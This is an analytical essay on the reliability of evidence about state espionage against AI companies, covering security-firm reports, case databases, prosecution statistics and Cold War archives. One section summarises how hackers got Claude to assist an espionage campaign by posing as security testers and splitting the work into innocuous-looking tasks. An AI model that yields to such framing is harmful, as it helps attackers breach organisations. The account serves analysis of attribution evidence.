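These totals don't prove much by themselves. Nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society, and many of the independent reports came from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto centre that Deibert directs and that deliberately looks for such attacks. The figures for a single Russian group, APT28, are more convincing. Two investigations that broke down the targets of its phishing emails found that civil society made up 21% in one campaign and 36% in another, the second-largest category both times. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28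 mentioned civil society, and two focused on it, evidently because the companies were more interested in the group's government and military victims.

Many small AI startups and university laboratories, like many charities, can't afford expensive security services. But security firms are keen to write about Chinese theft of AI, so a firm that caught spies in a university's AI laboratory would probably want to publish, if the university agreed. The bigger problem is that there may be no firm watching. Suppose spies break into 10 large AI developers and 30 startups, and security firms cover 80% of the large developers but 10% of the startups. Even if the firms catch every intruder at the organizations they cover, they will find 8 victims among the large developers and 3 among the startups. Readers would conclude that spies prefer large developers, although three quarters of the victims were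 startups.

CrowdStrike's data on universities are hard to interpret for the same reason. Intrusions at academic institutions rose 17% in the year to June 2026, the largest rise in any sector, and CrowdStrike attributed 45% of these intrusions to states. The rise could be due to more spying or to more universities buying CrowdStrike's software.

It may be unfair to expect security firms to fix this. Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed about the study, thinks publicly funded bodies should fill the gap if society finds the firms' coverage insufficient.

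### CrowdStrike's 58%

In June 2026 CrowdStrike announced that China-linked groups were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. Its press release was headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build" (CrowdStrike, 2026), but neither the 58% figure nor the examples given with it show that the headline is true.

The figure covers April 2025 to March 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the sector includes hardware, software, semiconductors and IT services, so AI developers are only a small part of it, and CrowdStrike didn't name the companies attacked. TechInformed gives the full breakdown as 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia.

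TechInformed also reports that CrowdStrike left out Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, because its volume of activity would have skewed the results. The group carried out 47% of all state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the sector, meaning those in which a person is at work inside the network. The press release gives both the 58% and 47% figures without mentioning the exclusion, although they can't be shares of the same total.

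The CrowdStrike podcast *China Targets Technology to Steal AI Capabilities It Can’t Build* describes the 58%, too, as a share of interactive intrusions. If both figures have the same basis, counting Famous Chollima lowers China's share to about 31%. Leaving the group out is defensible, since CrowdStrike thinks it mainly wants money and the 58% may be a better guide to who is spying, but readers need to know that it was left out.

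The number of intrusions may also be small. The smallest total that fits the four percentages is 41, split 24, 9, 6 and 2, though much larger totals also fit. If there were only 41, five more Iranian intrusions would have cut China's share to 52%.

CrowdStrike's August report, which covers nine of the same months as the June report, gives a very different impression. It includes automated attacks for the first time and attributes 59% of intrusions against technology companies to states, including 44% to Famous Chollima alone. That leaves 15% for every other state group, so China accounted for at most about a quarter of the state total. The criminal share fell from 65% of interactive intrusions in the June report to 41% of all intrusions in the August one. Hackers probably didn't change their habits that much, so most of the difference must come from the counting rules.

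The summary by CrowdStrike (2026) is more careful than the press release about whether anyone saw AI technology being stolen. It describes AI capabilities as "likely a high-value target" for China, but none of its examples includes a theft of AI technology. One group targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications, another tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations in various sectors, and a third maintained access to North American technology companies.

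CrowdStrike seems to have inferred the aim from China's industrial priorities and the kinds of companies attacked. The guess is reasonable, but CrowdStrike also points out that spies break into technology companies to reach their customers. Two days after the press release, The Washington Times (2026) reported as fact that the Chinese groups "are stealing valuable AI technology".

### Anthropic's Chinese hackers

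Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the original account of the September 2025 campaign that the company later mentioned to investors. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude sometimes gave the hackers false results, such as passwords that didn't work.

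Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them were building AI.

In its announcement, Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report states this as fact, and neither document explains how the company reached this conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic called the same campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, but a month later it returned to "high confidence" in its filing for investors.

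One security consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Critics objected most to its lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations recognise the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on the University of Melbourne's website, noted that without these indicators defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. Government agencies had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese campaign.

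Others went further. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some researchers thought the story was "made up". Fabrication seems unlikely, because Anthropic was admitting that hackers had used its product to steal from companies, and it had told the authorities and some of the victims, who could have contradicted it. But Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

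When IBTimes UK published *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, Anthropic stood by its report but had not answered its critics. The report partly answers them by stating that the hackers relied mostly on open-source tools, which leave few distinctive traces, and that Anthropic had shared information privately with authorities and industry partners. These points explain the report's lack of malware signatures better than its lack of internet addresses, which Anthropic did publish for some other groups in 2026. They don't explain why the company gave no reasons for blaming China.

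The main difficulty is that Anthropic was the only public source. The victims could at most have found traces of common hacking tools in their networks. The hackers' conversations with Claude were on Anthropic's servers, so nobody else could check how much of the work the model had done or the evidence that pointed to a state.

The attribution may also have depended partly on the hackers' skill, since the 2025 report stresses that the operation was "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated". By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an attack, because AI had given lone hackers abilities that once required a large team. One operation in its 2026 report targeted about 50 organisations, scouted foreign governments' networks and collected publicly available military documents. At least two of the people running it were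 undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls this espionage but doesn't attribute it to the Chinese state.

China's involvement in the 2025 campaign is plausible, and Anthropic may have had excellent evidence for it. A database should still record it as Anthropic's judgement, not as an established fact.

### Why these sources are still worth using

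Without private companies, the public record of state hacking would be much thinner. Most of the public evidence about Stuxnet came from security firms. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant publicly traced a long series of thefts to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai, more than a year before the US indicted five of the unit's officers.

Other attributions have also held up. CrowdStrike described APT28 as Russian in 2016, and in 2018 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the group's hacking. Security researchers tracked i-Soon's hackers under names such as Aquatic Panda, RedHotel and Charcoal Typhoon before leaked company files and US charges showed who employed them.

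These successes don't show how often such companies are right, because an indictment or a leak can confirm a correct attribution, but a wrong one may go unchallenged. Prosecutors may also have relied on the companies' research, so an indictment may not be fully independent confirmation.

### Questions to ask of a company's report

- Whose networks or accounts could the company see, and which victims would it have missed?
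- What exactly does a percentage count, over what period, and what did the company leave out?
- Did anyone see the data being taken, or did the company infer what the intruders wanted?
- Does the evidence identify a group, its employer or a government's order?
- Can anyone else check the findings, for example against published indicators or a victim's own account?
- Has another company already described the same campaign under a different name?
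- Would the finding help to sell the company's products?

Anthropic's 2026 case study of GTG-20006 holds up fairly well against these questions. It includes indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods that July. Anthropic words the attribution cautiously, calling the group's methods and targets "consistent with" Russian state-linked espionage. Its figure of more than 20 targeted organisations needs careful reading because it includes some that appeared only in the hackers' plans or scouting.

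The case study also describes an actual theft, in which the hackers took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. They seemed particularly interested in AI vision software. This is much better evidence of a state-linked group stealing AI-related technology than anything in CrowdStrike's June announcement. The suspected state is Russia.

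## How cases enter public databases and what selection does to the totals

Researchers compile databases of the cases that companies, governments and courts disclose, and officials and journalists quote the totals. These totals can mislead even if every entry is correct, because some kinds of spying become public far more often than others. Statisticians call this selection bias.

Suppose that in one year hackers break into AI companies 80 times and insiders steal from them 20 times. Insiders are easier to identify and arrest than hackers abroad, so 40% of the insider thefts become public but only 5% of the intrusions do. The public record then contains 8 insider thefts and 4 intrusions, which makes insiders responsible for two thirds of the public cases but only one fifth of all cases.

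Dividing the 8 by 40% and the 4 by 5% would correct for this, but nobody knows the real rates. Tromblay calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. That could be right, but a survey of known cases can't establish it, because the known cases might look much the same if hackers took far more than insiders and were seldom caught.

Selection also changes what the typical spy in a database looks like. Suppose 100 careful insiders and 100 careless ones steal files, and investigators catch 10 of the careful ones and 50 of the careless ones. Five in six known thieves would be careless. A company that studied only these cases would prepare for people who upload hundreds of files to a personal account, and might give little thought to someone who photographs two pages a week for years.

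The number of known thieves in a group also depends on how many of its members investigators examine. Imagine two groups of 10,000 engineers, each with 20 thieves. Investigators examine 4,000 people in the first group and catch 8 thieves, and examine 1,000 in the second and catch 2. The first group then accounts for 80% of the known thieves, which may persuade investigators to watch it even more closely. If they divided the thieves they caught by the people they examined, they would get 1 in 500 for both groups and see that the two have the same share of thieves. Outsiders can seldom do this calculation because they don't know how many people investigators examined.

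### Six lists of cases

Six collections come up often in discussions of state spying, and none of them is a list of thefts from AI companies. Two cover Chinese espionage. One is a survey of spying against the United States, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The other, a larger collection by former CIA analyst Nicholas Eftimiades, held 855 cases in February 2025 (Cooper, 2025) and about 900 by that April (*Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases*, Small Wars Journal, 2025).

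Three collections cover hacking by many countries: the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker*, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), and the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data, which academics built to study conflict between pairs of rival states. The sixth collection is *MIT Technology Review*'s database of prosecutions under the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and targeted Chinese economic espionage.

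| Collection | Size | What gets in | Sources | Disputed attribution | Acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS survey | 224 instances since 2000 | Reported Chinese espionage against the US | Public reports | No separate label | No separate label |
| Eftimiades's collection | About 900 cases | Chinese espionage, broadly defined | Mainly court records and press reports | Unclear | Unclear |
| Council on Foreign Relations tracker | Nearly 200 at its launch, no current total stated | Hacking since 2005 with a suspected state sponsor | Other lists, security firms, media, books | Names the suspected sponsor and revises it if new evidence appears | No stated rule |
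| EuRepoC | 3,416 incidents that began in 2000–2024 | Hacking with a political side, and attacks on critical infrastructure | Over 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts | Has a code for "contested attribution" | No code for them among its types of attribution |
| Dyadic data | More than 400 incidents in 2000–2020 | Operations between rival states | Media, government and security firms' reports | Leaves out seriously doubtful cases | No stated rule |
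| MIT Technology Review database | 77 cases, over 150 defendants | Prosecutions tied to the China Initiative | Justice Department pages and court records | Records charges, not attributions | Records how each case ended |

The inclusion rules alone produce some of the patterns in these lists. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker includes only incidents with a suspected state behind them, so it can't show what share of hacking is the work of states. The Council also admits to a bias towards countries where English is widely spoken, which it says explains why most of the victims are in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and India. An American break-in at a Chinese AI laboratory would be unlikely to appear in the tracker. It would be more likely to appear in the dyadic data, which covers China and the United States as rivals but excludes spying between allies.

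Whether EuRepoC records an attack can depend on who is blamed for it. According to EuRepoC's *Methodology*, an incident needs a political dimension. The target may be political, somebody may link the attacker to a state or a political motive, or politicians may make an issue of the attack. Since February 2023, EuRepoC has also recorded every attack on critical infrastructure, whoever carried it out. Suppose hackers break into ten AI startups that don't count as critical infrastructure, and security firms blame a state for two of the break-ins. If politicians ignore the other eight, EuRepoC will record only the two blamed on a state, so all the recorded break-ins will appear to be the work of states.

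Searching for a particular victim can fail too. Under the EuRepoC (2023) codebook, coders name only the parent company when hackers hit part of a multinational, so a theft from Google DeepMind would presumably appear under Alphabet. EuRepoC handles attribution better than most lists. Coders can enter several attributions for one incident, with the date of each, who made it, and whether it came in a technical report, a political statement or an indictment. They can also mark a group that experts generally link to a state, even if nobody has made that link for the incident being coded.

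### What is in the CSIS total

The CSIS survey publishes its entries, so readers can check what the 224 instances include. At least two seem to be duplicates. The entries for April 2005 and April 2006 describe an intrusion into NASA's networks in identical words, and the hacking of 23 gas pipeline companies appears under both June 2012 and February 2013.

Other entries fit the word "espionage" only loosely. One describes bank fraud that sent $11 million from small American businesses to Chinese trading companies. Another describes an attack that flooded the website GitHub with traffic, apparently without stealing anything. A third concerns David Lee, a paint company manager who copied trade secrets before taking a job at the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, a Japanese company.

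The survey also treats some failed prosecutions as established thefts. It says Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge conspired to steal chip designs, although their trial ended without a conviction. Its first entry accuses three men of forming a joint venture to steal secrets from the telecoms company Lucent. One jumped bail in 2004, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two a year later.

CSIS calls its list "more anecdotal than we would like" and says it likely underestimates the true scope of the problem. Doubtful entries inflate the total, while missing cases reduce it. Readers can remove the doubtful entries themselves, but they can't identify the missing cases from the list.

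The survey classes 46% of incidents as hacking, but selection could make that figure almost meaningless. If 5% of hacking operations and 40% of other spying become public, as in the invented example above, hacking makes up about 87% of Chinese espionage against the United States. If the rates are reversed, it makes up about 10%.

While building its database, MIT Technology Review found that failed cases can also disappear from official lists. Soon after its reporters asked the Justice Department about the China Initiative in 2021, the department removed 39 defendants from its web page on the programme, including some whose cases had collapsed. A success rate calculated from the revised page would have been higher than one calculated from the page a month earlier.

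### How far the lists overlap

No published study appears to measure how far all six collections overlap, but smaller checks on court cases have found gaps. For *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018), the lawyer and legal scholar Andrew Kim searched the federal courts' electronic records for every case under the Economic Espionage Act. He used the 136 cases he found, but when he compared his search with a California law firm's database, he saw that he had missed 43 of the firm's cases. Ten came from two court districts that don't allow searches by statute, and Kim thinks clerical errors probably explain the other 33.

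On these figures, the search missed roughly a quarter of the cases, even though prosecutors had filed all of them in open court. Hanming Fang and Ming Li had similar trouble a few years later in *Red Scare?* (2021), finding 210 cases through the court system and another 43 in press releases. Researchers who look for secret operations are unlikely to find a larger share.

Agreement between lists can also be misleading, because compilers copy from one another. The Council on Foreign Relations drew on a CSIS list of cyber incidents and a logbook by the security firm Kaspersky. In *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*, it also thanks two security companies for suggesting cases. The entries for a hack in three databases may therefore all rest on one company's blog post. This can distort estimates of missing cases that are based on the overlap between lists.

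*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) is the most thorough merger of sources so far. The two economists combined court filings, about 3,000 Justice Department web pages, company announcements and news searches with the lists of CSIS, MIT Technology Review, Kim and others. They checked each incident by hand and ended up with 164 cases of attempted economic espionage against US companies. They say no single source would have been enough, partly because the government doesn't prosecute every case.

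### Who gets prosecuted

Most arguments about bias in these prosecutions start from Kim's 2018 study, which covers 187 people charged with economic espionage or trade secret theft between 1997 and 2015. Court records rarely give a defendant's ethnicity, so Kim classified people by name as Western, Chinese, other Asian or Arabic and compared what happened to each group.

Defendants with Chinese names made up 17% of the total before 2009 and 52% from then on. About 21% of them were never proven guilty of any serious crime, because a jury acquitted them or prosecutors dropped every charge, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. Kim calls these people "possibly innocent" and also includes two other Asian defendants who pleaded guilty only to making false statements. Convicted defendants with Chinese names received average sentences of 25 months, compared with 11 months for those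 with Western names.

Kim concedes that the growing share of Chinese defendants could mean more Chinese spying, more investigation of Chinese suspects, or both. The difference in sentences could reflect more serious thefts, but he couldn't measure how serious the thefts were. The 21% figure also rests on only ten people, and Kim used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one.

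*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), a larger update, found similar results. It covers 276 defendants up to 2020 and was sponsored by the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. Of the defendants of Chinese descent, 25% were possibly innocent, again compared with 11% of those with Western names. The summary overstates this finding in saying that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused". As the update itself explains, prosecutors sometimes drop charges against guilty people, for example because a judge has excluded key evidence.

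Very little of what the FBI investigates reaches this kind of dataset. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), the FBI's director said in January 2022 that over 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. He added that the bureau opened a new counterintelligence case against China about every 12 hours, or about 730 a year. In the first three years of the Trump administration, prosecutors charged about 16 people a year under the Economic Espionage Act, and not all of those cases involved China. The gap between cases opened and people charged doesn't measure undetected or unpunished thefts, because many counterintelligence cases have nothing to do with trade secrets and an investigation doesn't prove that anyone stole anything.

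### Were the cases against Chinese defendants weaker?

If prosecutors are prejudiced against Chinese suspects, we would expect them to bring weaker cases against those suspects, and more of those cases to fail. Fang and Li tested this with 253 cases involving 419 defendants, some of them companies. Among the defendants whose cases were closed, 30 of the 99 with Chinese names (30.3%) won a dismissal or an acquittal, compared with 39 of the other 215 (18.1%).

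A well-known weakness of the test is that outcomes can differ between groups even when prosecutors apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose they charge anyone they have at least a 60% chance of convicting, whatever the person's name. If they have a 90% chance against a typical Western-named suspect and a 70% chance against a typical Chinese-named one, perhaps because witnesses are in China, then 10% of the first group and 30% of the second will go free.

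Fang and Li respond with a model in which potential spies react to the risk of prosecution. If cases against one group succeeded more often, prosecutors would pursue that group harder. Fewer of its members would then spy, and the success rate would fall until it matched the minimum prosecutors demand for that group. In this model, a lower success rate against Chinese defendants means prosecutors hold them to a lower standard of evidence.

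The model relies on a strong assumption that spies can judge the risk they face. Prosecutors bring only 10 to 15 of these cases a year, so an engineer who is thinking of copying files can't know the risk precisely. Fang and Li's second test is more persuasive. They repeated the comparison on cases they considered borderline and found the same gap, although someone else might have chosen different cases.

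The gap also depends on how one counts fugitives, since 24 of the 33 in the data have Chinese names. If all 33 counted as guilty, the gap would narrow to about 24% against 17%. But fleeing doesn't prove guilt. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, remained in China after US prosecutors charged her in 2008. She returned in 2013 to stand trial, and a jury acquitted her on every count.

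In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon argues that Kim's first study has serious methodological flaws and that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable. CSIS agrees about nationality, reasoning that Chinese citizens are easier to recruit than Americans of Chinese descent. Nationality may well help to explain who steals for China, but it explains the failed cases less well, because in Kim's update possible innocence was more common among Asian Americans (about one in three) than among all Asian defendants (about one in four). However, Kim assumed that defendants were US citizens unless a document showed otherwise, so some of those counted as Asian Americans may have been foreigners.

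These studies also leave out people such as Xiaoxing Xi and Anming Hu, whom prosecutors accused of helping China but charged under other laws. Gorski and Toomey (2021), in *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*, argue that the government's targeting of Asian communities therefore reaches further than Kim's figures suggest. The legal scholar Rowe examined the prosecutions of prominent professors and found that courts convicted almost all of them of some crime but prosecutors charged none with economic espionage, so a database entry that labels any of these cases "espionage, convicted" is wrong.

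There is fairly good evidence that cases against defendants with Chinese names fail more often. The reason is less clear. Prejudice would explain it, but so would pressure to file charges early, before a suspect can leave the country.

### Press releases and China's share

The Justice Department doesn't announce every case. Kim found press releases about 80% of defendants with Asian names and 51% of those with Western names. If prosecutors charged 100 people from each group, someone relying on press releases would find 80 defendants with Asian names and 51 with Western names, and conclude that 61% of those charged had Asian names.

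Fang and Li's data show a similar pattern. People with Chinese names make up 32% of the defendants found through court records and 60% of those added from press releases. The press releases mostly date from 2014 onwards, when Chinese defendants had become more common, so this difference overstates the effect of publicity.

Estimates of China's share of known cases vary even more:

| Source | What the percentage counts | China's share |
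|---|---|---|
| Kim, 2018 | Cases under the Economic Espionage Act, 1997–2015 | 34% |
| Fang and Li | Cases under the same act, 1996–2021 | 36% |
| Kim, 2021 | Defendants under the same act, 1996–2020 | 46% |
| Kao and Tadepalli | Prosecuted and unprosecuted economic espionage, 1995–2024 | 79% |
| Justice Department, 2020 | Its prosecutions for economic espionage in the narrow sense | About 80% |

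The figures vary mostly because each source defines a case differently. About half of Fang and Li's cases involve people who allegedly stole from one American company to help another. Without these cases, China's share in their data rises from 36% to about 73%, close to the figures at the bottom of the table.

Even the best of these percentages cover only the thefts that American investigators found after years of looking hardest for Chinese ones, so applying them to AI espionage as a whole would be a mistake. If another country's intelligence service is better at avoiding detection, or if the US government handles its cases privately, that country's share will be too low in every row.

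### When a total moves

A database's total can rise because spying increased or because compilers recorded more of it. The 2022 edition of CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* listed 152 instances, and the current edition lists 224. EuRepoC had more than 1,400 incidents when it introduced its dashboard in November 2022 (Schulze, *Quantifying Cyber Conflict*, 2022). The latest version of its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416, but in between the project started recording all attacks on critical infrastructure.

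Changes in sources can have the same effect. According to the *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (Harry, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the University of Maryland's database began using a news-monitoring service that covers more than 60 languages. If recorded attacks on non-English-speaking countries jump after that change, the new source will be the first explanation to consider.

Compilers sometimes overlook how much changes in reporting affect their totals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*, which announced the tracker's launch, counted 16 suspected state sponsors. The tracker now counts 34. More countries have probably taken up hacking, but security firms have also investigated more of them. CSIS warns that growth in its list after 2009 could reflect more reporting, because US officials became readier to blame China. Yet it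 treats a dip after the 2015 agreement between the United States and China as a real decline in spying, although the dip could also reflect less reporting.

Whether a trend rises or falls can depend on whether a database counts operations or targets. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger) reports that EuRepoC recorded 211 operations against EU countries in 2024 and 179 in 2025, a fall of 15%, while the number of EU targets hit by those operations rose from 357 to 388. The 2025 figures date from February 2026 and are probably incomplete.

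Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. MIT Technology Review reported that Justice Department cases fell from 105 under President Obama to 52 between 2016 and 2020. In Kim's update, those are numbers of defendants, not cases, and the 105 covers eight years while the 52 covers about three and a half. The annual average rose from 13.1 defendants under Obama to 16.3 in Trump's first three years.

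### Linwei Ding in February, August and October

A database entry on Ding, the former Google engineer, would have needed two revisions in 2026.

| Month | Standing convictions | What a hasty compiler might enter | A better entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 7 for espionage, 7 for theft | Stole AI secrets for the Chinese government | Jury verdict of economic espionage; state direction not shown |
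| August | 0 for espionage, 7 for theft | No change | Trade secret theft; judge acquitted him of espionage |
| October | 0 for espionage, 7 for theft | US sanctions China over AI espionage | As in August, with sanctions on five Chinese entities; appeal pending |

FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a think tank policy brief published in February, three days after the verdict, makes an easy mistake by saying that Ding stole the technology "on behalf of the Chinese government". The jury did not have to find that to convict him.

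Some careful databases would miss the August acquittal for a different reason. Kim's method gives each defendant one final outcome, and Ding would count as guilty before and after the ruling because his theft convictions fall under the same act as the espionage charges. Fang and Li's main outcome variable wouldn't change either, but they also record the number of guilty counts for each offence. Ding's guilty counts for espionage would drop from seven to zero.

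The October sanctions could undo the correction, because a compiler who treats sanctions as a form of attribution, as EuRepoC's codebook does for hacking, might mistake them for a new finding against China. Separate fields for the thief, the intended beneficiary, the state's role and the legal outcome would prevent most of these errors, especially if each field included the date it was last checked.

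### A warning that became a theft

In April 2025 several news sites covered a report on how vulnerable American AI data centres were to Chinese spying and sabotage. The OECD's monitor uses AI to sort such news into "incidents", where harm has happened, and "hazards", where it could happen. Its entry for this coverage, *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks*, is labelled an "AI incident" although its title refers to risks.

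According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the report documents past attacks in which somebody stole AI models' intellectual property. But the entry doesn't name a victim or a thief, or say when any theft took place. It lists the government as the affected party, although the data centres belong to companies.

The monitor's AI also appears to classify articles inconsistently. Of the five articles attached to the entry, it classed three as describing an incident and two as describing a hazard. It classed *Time* magazine's article as describing a hazard, on the grounds that it reported no actual harm, but classed two Yahoo articles as describing an incident, even though they have the same headline and look like the same story.

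The entry may reflect a real theft, but before counting it, a researcher would have to go back to the report and check what it establishes and on what evidence. Anyone who just downloaded the monitor's incidents would add a Chinese theft from an American AI data centre to the total for April 2025, which is only when the articles appeared. The OECD warns users not to present the monitor's information as its own official view.

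### What the lists are good for

One well-documented case is enough to show that a method works. Xiaoqing Zheng hid stolen files inside a picture, and that method is worth guarding against no matter how many thieves have used it. Security staff can test whether their own company would notice each method in these databases.

In Kao and Tadepalli's data, thieves targeted the semiconductor industry most often, which should worry companies that design AI chips. In over half of the cases the economists could rank, the victim was one of the three largest listed companies in its narrow industry. Thieves probably prefer market leaders, but large companies also have more staff to notice a theft and may find it easier to interest the FBI.

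If a list contains twelve separate, well-evidenced thefts, at least twelve took place, however many others stayed hidden. To get a minimum count of thefts by states, a researcher would have to remove duplicates, failed prosecutions and cases in which the only link to a government is the suspect's nationality. CSIS's total of 224 hasn't been filtered this way, so it isn't a minimum count of thefts by states.

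Kao and Tadepalli found that revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years at companies whose secrets were stolen. Companies where the theft failed had no such decline, which is good evidence that the thefts caused the damage in these cases. But a company that suffers badly has more reason to investigate and call the FBI, so the average unnoticed theft may do much less harm. The total damage from all thefts is still likely to be greater than the known cases show.

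## What Cold War archives revealed about undetected spying

Lists of known espionage cases leave out spies whom nobody caught and those whom a government dealt with quietly. Outsiders later obtained some of the own records of a few Cold War intelligence services. These records make it possible to compare what people knew at the time with what the spies were doing.

### How American codebreakers read Soviet cables

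In February 1943 the US Army began to study coded telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad, because an intelligence officer, Carter Clarke, had heard rumours of secret peace talks between Stalin and Germany. The project, later known as Venona, found no sign of such talks, but many of the telegrams turned out to be reports from Soviet intelligence officers about their agents.

Soviet clerks encrypted these messages twice. They replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then added random digits from a pad that only the sender and receiver had. Nobody can break this system if each page of the pad is used only once, but the Soviet centre that made the pads had duplicated some pages. When analysts found two messages that used the same page, they could work out and remove the random digits, then start reconstructing the codebook. They read the first messages in 1946 and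 had translated about 3,000 by the time the project ended in 1980.

Their success varied enormously by year and office. These figures for KGB messages to Moscow come from the NSA's formerly secret internal history, *Venona* (Benson and Phillips):

| Office and year | Messages sent (estimate) | Translated at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1,277 | 23 | 1.8% |
| New York, 1943 | 1,356 | 205 | 15% |
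| New York, 1944 | 860 | 418 | 49% |
| New York, 1945 | 1,199 | 51 | 4% |
| Washington, 1945 | 2,338 | 36 | 1.5% |

Together, that is about 10% of the messages. Even 1944 is less complete than it looks, because some translations contain only a few words.

### How many Americans worked for Moscow?

*Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 1999) counts 349 American citizens, immigrants and permanent residents in the cables who had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Nearly 200 of them are known only by their cover names. Benson and Phillips count 145 identified American agents and guess that there were about 100 more. The two sources therefore give similar numbers of identified agents and differ mainly on how many Americans are behind the remaining cover names. In the New York KGB traffic alone, 322 cover names are unidentified, but some belong to Soviet officers, and most appear three times or fewer.

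Very few of these 349 people went to court. Haynes and Klehr name six who did, less than 2%, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom Britain prosecuted. Their list omits Ethel Rosenberg and the courier Harry Gold, among others, but even a dozen prosecutions would be only about 3%. When the government identified others, it eased them out of their jobs or otherwise made sure they were no longer a threat.

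Theodore Hall, a young physicist who passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos, shows why the share was so low. He admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him. The only direct evidence against him was in the cables, and the government wouldn't reveal them in court. Prosecutors never charged him, and the public didn't see the cables until 1995.

Officials who have caught several spies can easily believe they have caught all the important ones. In August 1950 AFSA, the codebreaking agency that preceded the NSA, wrote that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic spy ring. But Hall was still free, and nobody had identified two other atomic sources, known as Quantum and Fogel (later renamed Pers). Haynes and Klehr think all three were probably more valuable than David Greenglass, a machinist the FBI had arrested.

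Moscow learned of Venona long before the American public did. According to the NSA's *Venona Story*, a KGB agent named Bill Weisband worked in the codebreakers' Russian section. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also a Soviet spy, received summaries of the translations between 1949 and 1951. The CIA got its first official briefing on Venona in 1953.

Without access to the Venona cables, the public overestimated Soviet espionage in some cases and underestimated it in others. Senator Joseph McCarthy accused George Marshall, a former secretary of state, of taking part in a communist conspiracy, which the cables do not support. Many commentators later went too far the other way. By the 1980s they regarded Soviet spying as a small matter, and perhaps most historians at universities agreed.

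### What does being named in a cable prove?

Benson and Phillips warn that a name in Soviet intelligence traffic isn't certain proof that the person did anything secret or illegal. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, for example, had cover names. A KGB officer posing as a journalist might meet an American official who thought the conversation was ordinary, and some people in the cables may have been helping the FBI. Victor Navasky, a long-time editor of *The Nation*, objected that Haynes and Klehr's list of 349 people unfairly implies that everyone on it was involved in espionage.

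Analysts could also match a cover name to the wrong person. A footnote to one translation identified "Bumble-bee" as Greenglass, the atomic spy. Somebody later corrected the identification by hand to Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist.

The best-known dispute concerns Alger Hiss, a US diplomat convicted of perjury in 1950 for denying his dealings with a Soviet courier. A cable from March 1945 describes an agent called Ales who had worked for Soviet military intelligence since 1935 and had gone on to Moscow after the Yalta conference, as Hiss had. The FBI thought Ales was probably Hiss, and Benson and Phillips agree. Lowenthal, a lawyer who had represented Hiss, says Venona does not confirm Hiss's guilt. Ales reportedly supplied only military information and was still active in 1945, but the evidence at Hiss's trial was mostly State Department papers from 1938. The identification still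 seems more likely than not, since few people travelled from Yalta to Moscow with the American delegation, but it depends on much more than the text of the cable.

The cables are most convincing when several of them describe an agent delivering documents, or when an independent source tells the same story.

### A defector and two sets of copied notes

Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had carried documents and managed agents for the KGB, was one such source. On November 7, 1945, she gave the FBI a detailed account of her work. According to Time's *The White Case Record*, a letter reached the White House the next day. She accused several dozen government officials of helping Soviet intelligence, but she had no documents to prove it and had never met some of them.

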